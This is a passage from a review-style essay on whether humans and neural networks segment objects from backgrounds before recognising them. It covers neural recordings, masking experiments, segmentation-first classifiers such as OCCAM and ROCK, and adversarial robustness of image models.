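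A reliable preference for one side appeared in 63 per cent of the neurons with squares and 46 per cent with photographs. These shares may be too high, because the researchers sometimes skipped the photographs when a neuron showed no obvious preference for squares. The signal was also only 44 per cent as strong for photographs as for squares. The isolated patches had no consistent effect across neurons, so most neurons must have depended on the surrounding scene.

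The neurons began to respond to the photographs after 44 milliseconds, and after 60 they began to signal which side of the border the object was on. The part of this signal that came from the wider scene appeared after 73 milliseconds, about the same as the signal for the larger squares (71). Williford and von der Heydt compare these figures with other researchers' recordings from IT, where neurons start to respond at about 80 milliseconds and distinguish shapes at about 130. They conclude that feedback from IT can't produce the border-ownership signal.

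This is the strongest neural evidence for the segment-first hypothesis, since the brain apparently begins to assign edges to objects before it recognises the objects. Familiar shapes could still influence people's choice of figure, because memory could change the assignment after it first appears. The signal is also far from a finished segmentation. Each neuron covers one short piece of an edge, and after a correction for random variation, only 13 neurons preferred the same side in more than 80 per cent of scenes.

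It is still unclear where the border-ownership signal comes from. *The speed of context integration in the visual cortex* (Sugihara, Qiu and von der Heydt, 2011) found that neurons signalled local properties of an edge within 13 milliseconds of their first response, but took longer to signal which side owned it. *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex* (Franken and Reynolds, 2021) reports that the signal in V4 appears first in the deep layers of the cortex, although responses to small stimuli do not start there. Both results would fit a short feedback loop between neighbouring areas. But *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* describes a model that assigns border ownership without feedback, so the delay alone doesn't prove that a loop exists.

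### How much the forward sweep can recognise

People recognise many objects so quickly that there seems to be little time for feedback. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed that people can categorise pictures very quickly, and VanRullen and Thorpe (2001) found EEG activity specific to objects within 150 milliseconds, as Seijdel, Loke and colleagues recount in *Recurrent processing during object recognition*. One explanation is that people recognise objects in these tasks from a loose collection of features, without working out how the features fit together or which belong to the object.

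Recordings from monkeys partly support this. *Early recurrent feedback* reports that researchers can identify a clearly visible object from the first responses in IT. *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) compared hundreds of "challenge" pictures, which primates recognised better than CNNs did, with pictures on which the two did equally well. Information sufficient to identify the object emerged in IT about 30 milliseconds later for the challenge pictures.

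CNNs also matched the beginning of the response in IT better than its later part. Their top layers explained about half of the variation in IT responses at first, but less than a fifth between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when the answers to many of the challenge pictures appeared. This would be expected if CNNs imitate the forward sweep but lack the recurrent processing that follows. The mismatch doesn't show that recurrent processing segments the picture, because pictures can be hard for many other reasons.

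### Masking objects on simple and complex backgrounds

Seijdel, Loke and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, tested whether recurrent processing matters more when an object is hard to separate from its surroundings. They cut birds, cats, fire hydrants, frisbees and suitcases out of photographs and placed each object on a plain grey background and on unrecognisable, scrambled photographs of low, medium and high complexity. Because the objects were the same on every background, they could not explain differences in results between backgrounds.

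People saw each picture for 34 milliseconds and pressed one of five keys to name its category. On half the 960 trials, five scrambled patterns, called masks, followed immediately, each for 100 milliseconds. Earlier research had found that such masks leave brain activity in the first 120 milliseconds mostly intact but weaken it after about 150, so they should mainly disrupt recurrent processing. Seijdel and colleagues first analysed data from 40 people and then tried to confirm the results with another 20.

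Without masks, people were right 96 to 97 per cent of the time. With masks, both groups did worse on medium and complex backgrounds than on simple ones. Only the second group also did reliably worse on them than on plain grey. Accuracy without masks was so close to perfect that it could hide differences in difficulty, so these results don't establish that masks do more harm when an object is harder to segment. Seijdel and colleagues accept that, on this evidence, they can't attribute the effect of the background to disrupted recurrent processing.

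The EEG results don't have that problem. Between 94 and 110 milliseconds, the signal depended on whether there was a background but not on how complex it was. Differences between levels of complexity appeared from 120 to 217 milliseconds, late enough for recurrent processing to be involved.

The researchers also trained a program on the EEG of five other people to distinguish the five categories, then applied it to the data from the main experiment. The table gives the earliest period, in milliseconds, when the program could tell the categories apart in the group of 40.

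| Background | Without masks | With masks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 92–115 | 92–115 |
| Low complexity | 92–115 | 155–217 |
| Medium complexity | 120–150 | never |
| High complexity | 155–217 | 221–275 |

In the first group, without masks, category information emerged later when the background was more complex. In the second group, of 20 people, the program succeeded without masks only for objects on plain grey. Seijdel and colleagues found similarly weak results when they drew random sets of 20 people from the first group, so the second group was probably too small to confirm the delays. The evidence for the delays therefore comes from only one group.

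Other experiments are consistent with this. *Beyond core object recognition* (Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues, 2019) found that masks lowered people's accuracy only when something partly covered the object. For partly covered objects, masks also weakened category information in the brain's magnetic signals between 185 and 237 milliseconds. *Scene complexity modulates degree of feedback activity during object detection* (Groen, Jahfari and colleagues, 2018) used natural photographs and found more feedback when the scene was complex. Koivisto and colleagues (2014) asked people to rate how hard objects were to separate from their backgrounds. According to Seijdel and colleagues, masks interfered more with the harder ones.

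*Recurrence affects the geometry* cites several studies in which recurrent processing contributed to recognising objects in plain view, so these results don't rule it out for simple pictures. Masks may also disrupt processes other than feedback. A newer method changes the picture instead of interrupting its processing. *The neural processes of illusory occlusion in object recognition* (Ramírez-Haro, Moerel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recognition is affected when part of an object appears to lie behind an illusory shape, which people see only by grouping separate pieces.

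### Background information in people and networks

Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply*, reanalysed the EEG recordings to find out what made the brain respond similarly to two pictures. Suppose the pictures are a cat on grey, a hydrant on grey and a cat on a complex background. The responses to the two cats should be similar if they mainly reflect the category, whereas the responses to the two pictures on grey should be similar if they mainly reflect the background.

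The presence of a background affected the EEG from 87 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the background's complexity from 91 and the object's category from 110. Category also had a much smaller effect. In four CNNs, early layers likewise distinguished pictures by background, and later layers increasingly by category. The better a layer distinguished pictures with a background from those without one, the better it tended to match the EEG (correlations of 0.62 to 0.99). Layers that represented categories well tended to match the EEG less, but this relation was reliable in only one network.

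Loke and colleagues conclude that people and networks both separate objects from their backgrounds as a step towards classifying them. The early effect is weak evidence for this, because a picture with a background contains more edges and more contrast than an object on grey, so a system could respond differently to the two without finding the object. Untrained networks with random weights also distinguished the two kinds of picture. Seijdel and colleagues say that their own earliest EEG difference could likewise come from additional low-level features.

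In trained networks, but not untrained ones, the effect of the background faded in the later layers as the effect of category grew. This is better evidence that learning to classify involves learning to ignore the background, and *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* argues that very deep networks can do this without recurrent connections. But the scrambled backgrounds in this experiment gave no information about the category. Loke and colleagues caution that when a background does predict the category, a network may not need to separate it from the object. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* reports that even arbitrary pairings of objects and backgrounds in training strongly affected how networks represented both.

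A network's success at predicting brain activity is therefore weak evidence that it recognises objects as people do. Much of the match may come from image statistics that both the network and the brain register early. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, likewise attribute the networks' predictive power to textures.

### Why the latencies do not settle the order

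| Signal | Recorded in | Milliseconds after the picture appears |
|---|---|---|
| Border ownership in photographs | monkeys, V2 | 60–73 |
| First responses in IT | monkeys, IT | about 80 |
| Enhancement of a textured figure | monkeys, V1 | about 120 |
| Selectivity for shape | monkeys, IT | about 130 |
| Presence of a background | people, EEG | 87 |
| Category of the object | people, EEG | 110 |
| Activity specific to objects | people, EEG | within 150 |

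It is unsound to argue that segmentation comes first by comparing border ownership at 60 milliseconds with shape selectivity at 130, or that recognition comes first by comparing category information at 110 milliseconds with figure enhancement at 120.

The second one combines results from people and from monkeys, whose brains are smaller and usually respond sooner. It also combines photographs or cut-out objects with squares that differ from their surroundings only in texture, and these squares may take longer to segment. Border ownership and figure enhancement are both signs of segmentation in monkeys, but they appear about 50 milliseconds apart, so the brain does not segment a picture at a single moment.

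The measured onset also depends on the method of analysis. In nearly the same EEG recordings, Loke and colleagues found category information from 110 milliseconds when they analysed all the backgrounds together, while Seijdel and colleagues found onsets from 92 to 217 milliseconds when they analysed each background separately. A weak signal also takes longer to stand out from noise, so a larger experiment can yield an earlier onset even if the timing in the brain is the same.

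Knowing exactly when a process starts would not show when it finishes or whether another process uses its result. V2 neurons might assign an edge to an object at 60 milliseconds while IT classifies the picture from other signals. A better experiment would record from V2 and IT in the same monkeys with the same photographs, then disrupt the border-ownership signal and test whether category information in IT decreases.

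### Segmentation when the scene requires it

The brain may recognize objects in simple scenes quickly, without fully segmenting them, and use more recurrent processing in complex scenes. This account fits these results better than a fixed order of segmentation and recognition does. It explains why category information appears so early for objects on plain grey backgrounds and why masks seem to impair recognition most when an object is partly covered or hard to separate from its background. It is also compatible with border ownership, since the brain could begin to assign edges to objects in every scene but need a more complete segmentation only in some. The evidence that the extra processing in complex scenes consists of segmentation is still mostly indirect.

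If this account is right, segmentation can explain only some of people's robustness. The participants in *Feature blindness* saw objects on plain white, where recognition may need little segmentation, and still failed to learn from a coloured bar. In complex scenes, background features probably reach IT before the brain has suppressed them, so they could bias the first guess, which recurrent processing could then correct. This might be why backgrounds mislead people who see a picture for only 80 to 200 milliseconds. But Seijdel and colleagues used backgrounds irrelevant to the category, and it remains to be tested whether masks would make people rely more on backgrounds that predict the category.

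## Networks that segment an image before classifying it

Researchers can add segmentation to a network and measure what changes, whereas they can't easily switch it off in people. If segmenting first protects people from spurious features, a network that receives only the object should also be harder to mislead. That result would show that segmentation can protect against spurious features, but not that it does so in people.

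### OCCAM

Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, built a system called OCCAM from existing networks, with no further training. It classifies a picture in five steps:

1. A segmentation network divides the picture into regions and produces a mask for each, without naming what the region contains. OCCAM discards masks that are tiny, that consist of more than 30 separate pieces, or that cover at least six of eight points around the picture's border, since these are probably background.
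2. For each remaining mask, OCCAM paints everything outside the region grey, crops the picture to a square around the region and enlarges the result to full size.
3. An image encoder, usually CLIP, turns each masked picture into a list of numbers.
4. A selection rule gives each masked picture a score for how likely it is to show the main object, and OCCAM keeps the one with the best score.
5. CLIP compares the chosen picture with phrases such as "A photo of a mailbox" and answers with the closest category.

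Rubinstein and colleagues tried two selection rules. The ensemble rule runs five CLIP models on each masked picture and measures the uncertainty of their predictions by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each category. With two categories, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The rule favours the region with the lowest average entropy, on the assumption that predictions are more certain for an object than for background.

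The correct-label rule chooses the region for which CLIP gives the correct label the highest probability. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues included it to find out how well OCCAM would work if it almost always selected the right region.

The table shows the results for one CLIP model with masks from the segmentation network HQES, which was not trained on any of the test collections. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water, and UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars with misleading surroundings. For these two, the table gives accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds over land. ImageNet-D contains generated pictures of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool. For CounterAnimal, the table gives the gap in accuracy between common and uncommon surroundings, so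 lower is better.

| Test | Whole picture | Masks, ensemble rule | Masks, correct-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, mismatched backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| CounterAnimal (gap) | 15.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

With the ensemble rule, masks helped on four of the tests but made CLIP worse on ImageNet-9. The near-perfect scores that the paper emphasises all come from the correct-label rule.

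That rule could also be right by luck. Waterbirds and UrbanCars have only two categories, so even a patch of sky may be classified correctly by chance, and the rule will tend to pick such a patch if CLIP misclassifies the object. Rubinstein and colleagues checked 100 Waterbirds pictures and found that the rule had chosen something other than the bird in only five. Accuracy with true masks of the birds was 96.7 per cent, slightly higher than with the rule, so luck probably explains little of the result on Waterbirds. There is no such check for the 100 per cent accuracy on UrbanCars.

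It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing the background, because OCCAM enlarges the object in the same step, and small objects are harder for both networks and people to recognise. Testing the same crops with the background left in would separate the two effects.

### Choosing the object takes recognition

True masks raised accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.1 percentage points, while the ensemble rule raised it by only 3.2. The HQES masks were good enough to reach 96.0 per cent with the correct-label rule, so most of the loss must come from choosing the wrong region. A simpler rule, which picks the region that a single CLIP model classifies most confidently, gave 78.6 per cent, which is worse than using no masks. CLIP can confidently classify a stretch of water as "waterbird", and the rule may then keep the water and discard the bird.

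This problem barely shows in ordinary photographs, where the two rules find objects almost equally well. Rubinstein and colleagues measured on ImageNet pictures how often each rule would rank a region containing the object above a background region. The correct-label rule did so about 90.1 per cent of the time and the ensemble rule 89.6 per cent. The rules differ by 9 points on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are misleading.

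Choosing the wrong mask can do less harm if the system marks the object and leaves the background visible. AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP, does this by taking the mask as an additional input channel. With the ensemble rule, masks raised its accuracy on ImageNet-9 from 90.2 to 91.2 per cent, whereas blanking out the background had lowered CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet-D, however, the same rule raised AlphaCLIP's accuracy from 23.5 to 44.7 per cent, a much smaller gain than CLIP's with blanked backgrounds.

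Both rules score a region by how CLIP classifies it, so OCCAM has to classify every region before selecting one as the object. It divides the image into regions without using categories, but it needs categories to separate figure from ground. This is closer to Rock's proposal, in which the visual system compares regions with memory and keeps one that matches, than to a strict sequence of segmenting and then classifying.

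OCCAM does use one cue that requires no recognition when it discards regions that surround the rest of the picture. People use several such cues, including symmetry and convexity. A selection rule based only on these kinds of cues would be a closer test of the segment-first hypothesis, because it would choose the object before classifying anything.

### What masking leaves behind

Even a perfect mask protects a classifier only from features outside the object. We can calculate how much such a mask protects against a perturbation spread over the whole image.

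Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats in grey pictures with 50,176 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. It multiplies every pixel by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. A positive total means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". An attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. To make a dog look like a cat, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. The total then falls by

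50,176 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 1.57

If the dog fills 30 per cent of the picture and the mask removes the rest, the attacker can still lower the total by 0.3 × 1.57, or about 0.47. But the mask also removes whatever the background contributed to the right answer. Here are three invented pictures of dogs:

| Picture | Score from the dog | Score from the background | Whole picture after the attack | Masked picture after the attack |
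|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.37 (cat) | 0.43 (dog) |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.37 (cat) | −0.17 (cat) |
| C | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.03 (dog) | −0.07 (cat) |

Masking corrects the answer for picture A, does not change it for B, and causes an error on C. In this classifier, masking improves robustness only when the object's share of the evidence exceeds its share of the picture's area, which is 30 per cent.

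The mask restricts the attacker as much as lowering the limit to 2.4 levels per pixel across the whole picture would. Deep networks are not linear, so this figure does not apply to them exactly, but many of them fail at even lower limits. In one experiment described below, changes of a single level reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 80 to 3.5 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't alter the mask. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) notes that most leading segmentation networks of the time were extended versions of image classifiers. They probably share some of the classifiers' weaknesses. An attacker who fools the segmentation network could make it cut away the dog's head or keep a misleading piece of the background.

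A mask also adds information, because its edge shows the region's outline. This helps if the mask fits the object, since CNNs can recognise many objects from silhouettes. But an inaccurate mask can introduce spurious features. If a segmentation network usually fails to separate hummingbirds from their feeders, a classifier trained on its masks could learn to associate a feeder-shaped bulge with hummingbirds.

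### Finding the parts first

Masking out the background leaves an object's own texture in place, so to ignore that texture, a network must also change how it classifies the object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) attempted this in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* with a system called ROCK, inspired by Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by their parts.

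ROCK first uses a segmentation network to label each location in the picture as background or as a particular part, such as a bird's head or a cat's leg. For each category, it keeps the largest connected area of each part and checks which parts touch. It then compares these connections with hand-written rules, for example that a bird's head joins its torso. The score for a category is

score = sum of (*N* × *P*) over the rules that match ÷ sum of *N* over all the category's rules

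*N* is how often the connection occurred in the training pictures, and *P* is the network's confidence summed over the two parts. If birds had only two rules, head–torso with an *N* of 900 and torso–wing with an *N* of 100, a picture that matched only the first with a *P* of 50 would score 900 × 50 ÷ 1,000, or 45. One that matched only the second with the same *P* would score 5. Wings are often hard to see, so a missing wing lowers the score only a little.

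Attackers can't calculate perturbations for ROCK in the usual way, because a rule either matches or doesn't, and a tiny change to a pixel normally has no effect on that. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore designed five attacks against it. Four were meant to make the segmentation network produce wrong labels, for instance by labeling the whole object as background. The fifth left out the matching step and targeted the rest of the score. For each test, they reported the most damaging attack.

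They also removed pieces of ROCK to see which mattered. The table gives percentage accuracy on photographs from ten categories, with each pixel perturbed by up to one or two levels. All the versions use nearly the same underlying network.

| Version | No attack | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 80.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Labels each location with a whole object | 82.2 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
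| Labels each location with a part | 84.8 | 19.4 | 1.7 |
| Parts and rules (ROCK) | 80.7 | 28.2 | 8.6 |

Labelling whole objects made the network somewhat more robust, and parts and rules each added to this at one level. On a larger collection with 125 categories, labelling whole objects helped much less. With changes of up to half a level, accuracy there was 23.1 per cent for the ordinary classifier, 24.9 for the network that labelled whole objects, 27.9 for the one that labelled parts and 31.3 for ROCK.

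Despite these gains, ROCK is still far less robust than people. Perturbations of two levels, which people cannot see, caused it to misclassify more than nine pictures in ten. ROCK did much better when the attacker could only submit pictures and observe the scores. In one such attack, with perturbations of up to eight levels, it classified 52.3 per cent of the ten-category pictures correctly, compared with 10.7 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. ROCK may have done better in these attacks partly because it is hard to find effective perturbations for it without knowing how it works.

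Adversarial training narrowed the difference between the two kinds of network. After this training, both were tested against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at eight levels. On the 125 categories, ROCK scored 11.8 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 10.5 per cent with the simplest training method. With a stronger method, ROCK scored 17.3 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 11.5 per cent.

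In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) replaced the hand-written rules with a tiny classifier trained jointly with the part-segmentation network. Their models were more accurate and more robust to adversarial perturbations than a ResNet-50 on three datasets. At the same level of robustness, their accuracy on unaltered images was up to 15 percentage points higher. The models also relied less on texture and were more robust to spurious correlations, findings that are more relevant to this question than resistance to attacks.

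Two of ROCK's designers have since pointed out limits of this work. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that ROCK's matching step may have made it look more robust than it is, because gradient-based attacks work poorly on such steps. This objection applies less to Sitawarin's design, since training its two stages together requires gradients to pass through both. But researchers had tested both designs only on small collections whose objects divide easily into parts, and Sitawarin and colleagues used just 11 broad categories from one of them.

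### Is it the segmentation that helps?

ROCK and Sitawarin's models are weaker evidence for segmenting first than they may seem. In ROCK, a label such as "bird's head" already includes the category. The segmentation network has to recognise a bird to mark its head, so it classifies the picture piece by piece, and the rules then combine the pieces into one answer. This process never separates an unknown object from its surroundings before recognition starts.

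These networks are also trained on much more detailed labels than ordinary classifiers. The labels mark where a bird's head, torso and legs are, not just that the photograph contains a bird. *Feature Averaging* (2024) shows mathematically and experimentally that more detailed labels can make a classifier more robust. The labels might therefore explain the gains even if the trained network didn't segment images.

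A newer design supports this explanation. Li, Liu and colleagues marked the parts of objects in 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and used a segmentation network to estimate the parts in the other photographs. They then trained an ordinary classifier with additional layers to predict the parts. These layers add no parameters or computation when the finished network classifies a picture, so it does not need to segment the picture first. Combined with adversarial training, this method was more robust than strong adversarially trained networks on the full ImageNet collection. It also did better on damaged and unusual pictures.

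People see objects move, handle them and watch parts come off, though they don't learn from labelled maps of heads and legs. If detailed training can make a network more robust without a segmentation step, this experience might do the same for people. One could test the role of segmentation more directly by training two networks on the same part labels and letting only one use its segmentation to classify.

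### Deeper networks rely less on the background

Networks might also learn to separate objects from backgrounds without masks or part labels. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues, 2020) tested seven CNNs with 6 to 152 layers on images of objects from 27 categories. The objects appeared on plain white backgrounds, in scenes where they would normally be found, and in scenes where they would not.

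Every network recognised objects less well in unfitting scenes than in fitting ones. The gap was largest for the 6-layer network and shrank with more layers, until the background made little difference. The 6-layer network did better with a fitting scene than with a white background, so it must have used the scene as evidence. People saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, followed by a second pattern. They did best with a white background, worse with fitting scenes and worst with unfitting ones.

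Adding noise to parts of the picture confirmed that the networks used both object and background. When the background suited the object, noise on the object lowered accuracy only modestly, because the background still indicated the answer. When the background was unsuitable, noise on the object lowered accuracy severely, while noise on the background improved it. The researchers also slid a grey square across each picture and measured how much the score for the right category changed. Covering the background changed the score less in deeper networks.

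In a second experiment, they trained networks with 6 to 34 layers on about 9,000 photographs of birds and other animals, either whole or with the background removed. All of the networks learned faster at first without backgrounds. This advantage lasted throughout training for the 6-layer network but soon disappeared for deeper ones. Deeper networks trained on whole photographs may have caught up by learning to filter out the background themselves, or by learning which backgrounds go with which animals. Maps of the networks' activity support the first explanation, because they show responses to the background fading gradually from layer to layer.

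The background faded gradually, and Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues found no point at which segmentation was complete and classification could begin. The layers that suppressed the background also computed the features that the network used to classify the object. If this counts as segmentation, it results from learning to classify, and it protects the network only from backgrounds that it has learned to ignore.

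### Grouping patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer might contain a more explicit record of which patches of a picture belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for one by training a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity without changing it. The probe received two patches and had to decide whether they came from the same object. The most successful version computes

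probability = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

*x* and *y* are the lists of numbers that the transformer uses to represent the two patches. The matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ select the combinations of those numbers that matter, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies *x* by *y*, it can detect a relation between the patches that can't be detected from either patch alone.

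Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The probe reached 90.2 per cent with the best transformer, a version of DINOv2. It reached 84.2 per cent with a transformer trained on category labels, 82.9 with CLIP, and only 76.3 with MAE, which had learned by filling in hidden patches. How well a transformer groups patches by object therefore depends on what it learns to do, not just on how it is built.

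Li, Salehi and colleagues also followed the grouping through the layers of DINOv2, using a picture of three red cars and a red boat. Early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, and middle layers grouped the patches of each car. Later layers increasingly treated all the cars as one group. This roughly resembles segmentation followed by classification, but the evidence is a single picture, and the network never turns the first grouping into a finished mask that later layers receive in place of the image.

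Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the grouping is also mostly local. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without linking distant ones. Singal measured how the probability of the answer "same object" depends on the distance *d* between two patches that do belong together, and fitted the curve

probability = *a* × e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

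On one collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The part of the signal that depends on distance therefore falls to 37 per cent of its starting value at 5.5 patches and 14 per cent at 11. The rest, *c*, was about 0.43 and did not change with distance. Accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5 per cent for the smallest objects and 61.6 per cent for the largest, which contain more distant pairs.

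The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart patches from neighbouring objects when both objects belonged to the same category. Comparing the patches' similarity directly, without a trained probe, gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. Singal concludes that part of the signal tracks the category and not the individual object. This is a recent preprint by one researcher, and some of the fading with distance is expected because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. But the confusion between objects of the same category suggests that grouping and recognition are mixed together in these networks too.

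A probe can find information that the network hardly uses, so Li, Salehi and colleagues shuffled the grouping signal between patches to test whether DINOv2 uses it. The network became worse at telling individual objects apart, with its score on a standard measure of overlap falling from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. It also did worse on the task it had originally learned. They did not test whether it became worse at classifying objects or relied more on backgrounds.

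CLIP shows that a network can represent which patches belong together and still misclassify an object because of its surroundings. The probe recovered some of this grouping from CLIP, but a CLIP model of the same size classified only 17.6 per cent of the ImageNet-D pictures correctly. Its accuracy rose to 60.4 per cent when OCCAM masked and enlarged the regions and chose one with the ensemble rule.

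## Other explanations of human robustness

People might ignore spurious features for reasons that have little to do with segmenting the image they are viewing. Their early visual system may filter out fine detail before recognition starts. They may have learned to rely on coarse shapes through years of blurred and low-contrast vision. They may also have learned what belongs to an object by watching objects move and by handling them. These explanations are compatible with one another and with the one Malhotra et al. proposed in *Feature blindness*, that people have limited cognitive resources, but they don't all apply to the same features.

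### Edge filters in early vision

Many neurons in V1 respond to edges or stripes of a particular orientation and width. Neuroscientists usually model them with Gabor filters, whose weights are a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve:

weight = exp(−(*x*² + γ²*y*²) ÷ 2σ²) × cos(2π*x* ÷ λ + φ)

Here *x* runs across the stripes of the wave and *y* runs along them. The wavelength λ is the combined width of one positive and one negative stripe, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. σ sets how quickly the weights fade to zero, and a smaller γ makes the filter longer. Rotating the axes gives filters for other orientations.

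An edge that runs along the stripes lines up bright pixels with positive weights over the whole length of the filter, and the products add up. An isolated pixel is multiplied by only one weight. With λ at 5 pixels, σ at 2.8 and γ at 1, an edge produces about 6 times the response of an isolated pixel with the same contrast, or about 12 times if the filter is twice as long. Doubling λ and σ roughly quadruples this ratio, because the edge then covers about four times as many useful weights while the pixel still covers only one. Patterns much finer than the stripes, or at right angles to them, fall on positive and negative weights about equally, so their products mostly cancel.

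Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters in eight orientations and trained the remaining layers as usual. Each network's filters shared one wavelength, between 3 and 8 pixels. The images were greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs at their original 32×32 size. Once the wavelength reached 4 or 5 pixels, accuracy was nearly the same whether the planted pixel indicated the right category, indicated a wrong one or was missing. The black and white noise also stopped affecting the network, though a category's typical brightness still had some influence.

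The filters probably caused most of the improvement, because they ended the network's reliance on the black and white noise as well as the pixel, and the pictures with that noise were already grey in the main experiments. Removing colour may also have helped, because the pixel's colour had been a clue to the category in those experiments.

The filters also cut the network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from about 95 per cent to about 70. Malhotra and colleagues argue that this drop shows how much ordinary CNNs depend on fine patterns that people ignore, but they accept that losing colour and using one wavelength at a time contributed. I suspect these contributed a lot. People have similar filters in V1 and still classify about 94 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, presumably because their filters cover many scales. A network with filters at all these scales might recover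 much of the accuracy, but it would include the finest filters, and the planted pixel still had some effect when those were used.

*Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2019) suggests that people may be less vulnerable to spurious features because the architecture of their visual system restricts which features they can use. Neurons that respond to oriented edges develop even in animals that have never seen anything, so this restriction wouldn't have to be learned. But edge filters alone aren't enough, because ordinary CNNs learn some too, alongside other filters that let the spurious pixel through.

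The main weakness of this explanation is that larger features pass the filters, as Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge. The coloured bars in *Feature blindness* were large enough for anyone to see, but people still failed to learn from them. A bird feeder or a kitchen would also pass the filters. Early filtering explains well why people ignore a stray pixel or fine noise, but it explains almost no other cases well.

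### The band of detail people use

Later stages of vision might restrict the usable detail further. Researchers measure detail by its spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues tested which frequencies people and networks need in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023). They had 14 people and 76 networks sort grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, after adding noise confined to one octave (a doubling of frequency). For each of seven octaves, they found how strong the noise had to be to reduce accuracy to 50 per cent. If weak noise is enough, the person or network depends on that octave.

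People depended on a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bands were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide, so noise that didn't affect people could still mislead a network. Across the networks, the position, width and sensitivity of the band together accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in shape bias. Networks with narrower bands tended to prefer shape.

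Such a band would weaken a stray pixel without removing it. A single pixel has equal energy at every frequency, so in a picture 224 pixels wide, a filter that passed only this octave would keep about 15 per cent of the pixel's energy. People can also use other frequencies when they have to. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and contain no real detail finer than 16 cycles per image, yet people recognise nearly all of them. Subramanian and colleagues note that removing frequencies from a picture gives different results from masking them with noise, so the octave may better describe which noise disturbs people than which frequencies they can use.

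A front end modelled on V1 doesn't seem to give a network a band as narrow as people's. Subramanian and colleagues cite a finding by Dapello and colleagues that a first layer tuned like V1 made networks more robust. VOneNet, the network with that layer, was one of the 76 tested, and all 76 had a band more than twice as wide as people's.

Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training and found that the more robust versions had wider bands, further from the human width. They nevertheless suggest that narrowing the band might help. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*.

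Researchers began with networks that had learned to classify pictures while matching human brain activity. Matching later visual areas had made these networks more robust to adversarial perturbations. To estimate which spatial frequencies a network relied on, the researchers measured the frequencies at which the perturbations that fooled it had the most energy. The share of that energy within the octave people use to recognize objects had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

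Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on that octave by scrambling all the other frequencies in 30 or 50 per cent of the training pictures. The networks did rely more on it, but they were less robust than ordinary networks. Training networks to rely on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image brought small gains at best, and training them to rely on both bands also made them less robust. They conclude that the human band is probably a by-product of more human-like representations and not the cause of human robustness.

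This is fairly strong evidence against the band explaining why adversarial perturbations affect people so little. It is weaker evidence about planted pixels or backgrounds, which Shao and colleagues did not test. Their networks also received every frequency when tested, and a preference for the band learned in training may protect less than a filter that blocks all other frequencies.

### Blurred and faint pictures

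Much of what people see is blurred, because resolution drops steeply away from the centre of gaze and things nearer or farther than the point of focus are not sharp. Most photographs used to train networks are sharp, and training only on sharp pictures does not encourage a network to learn features that remain detectable in blurred images.

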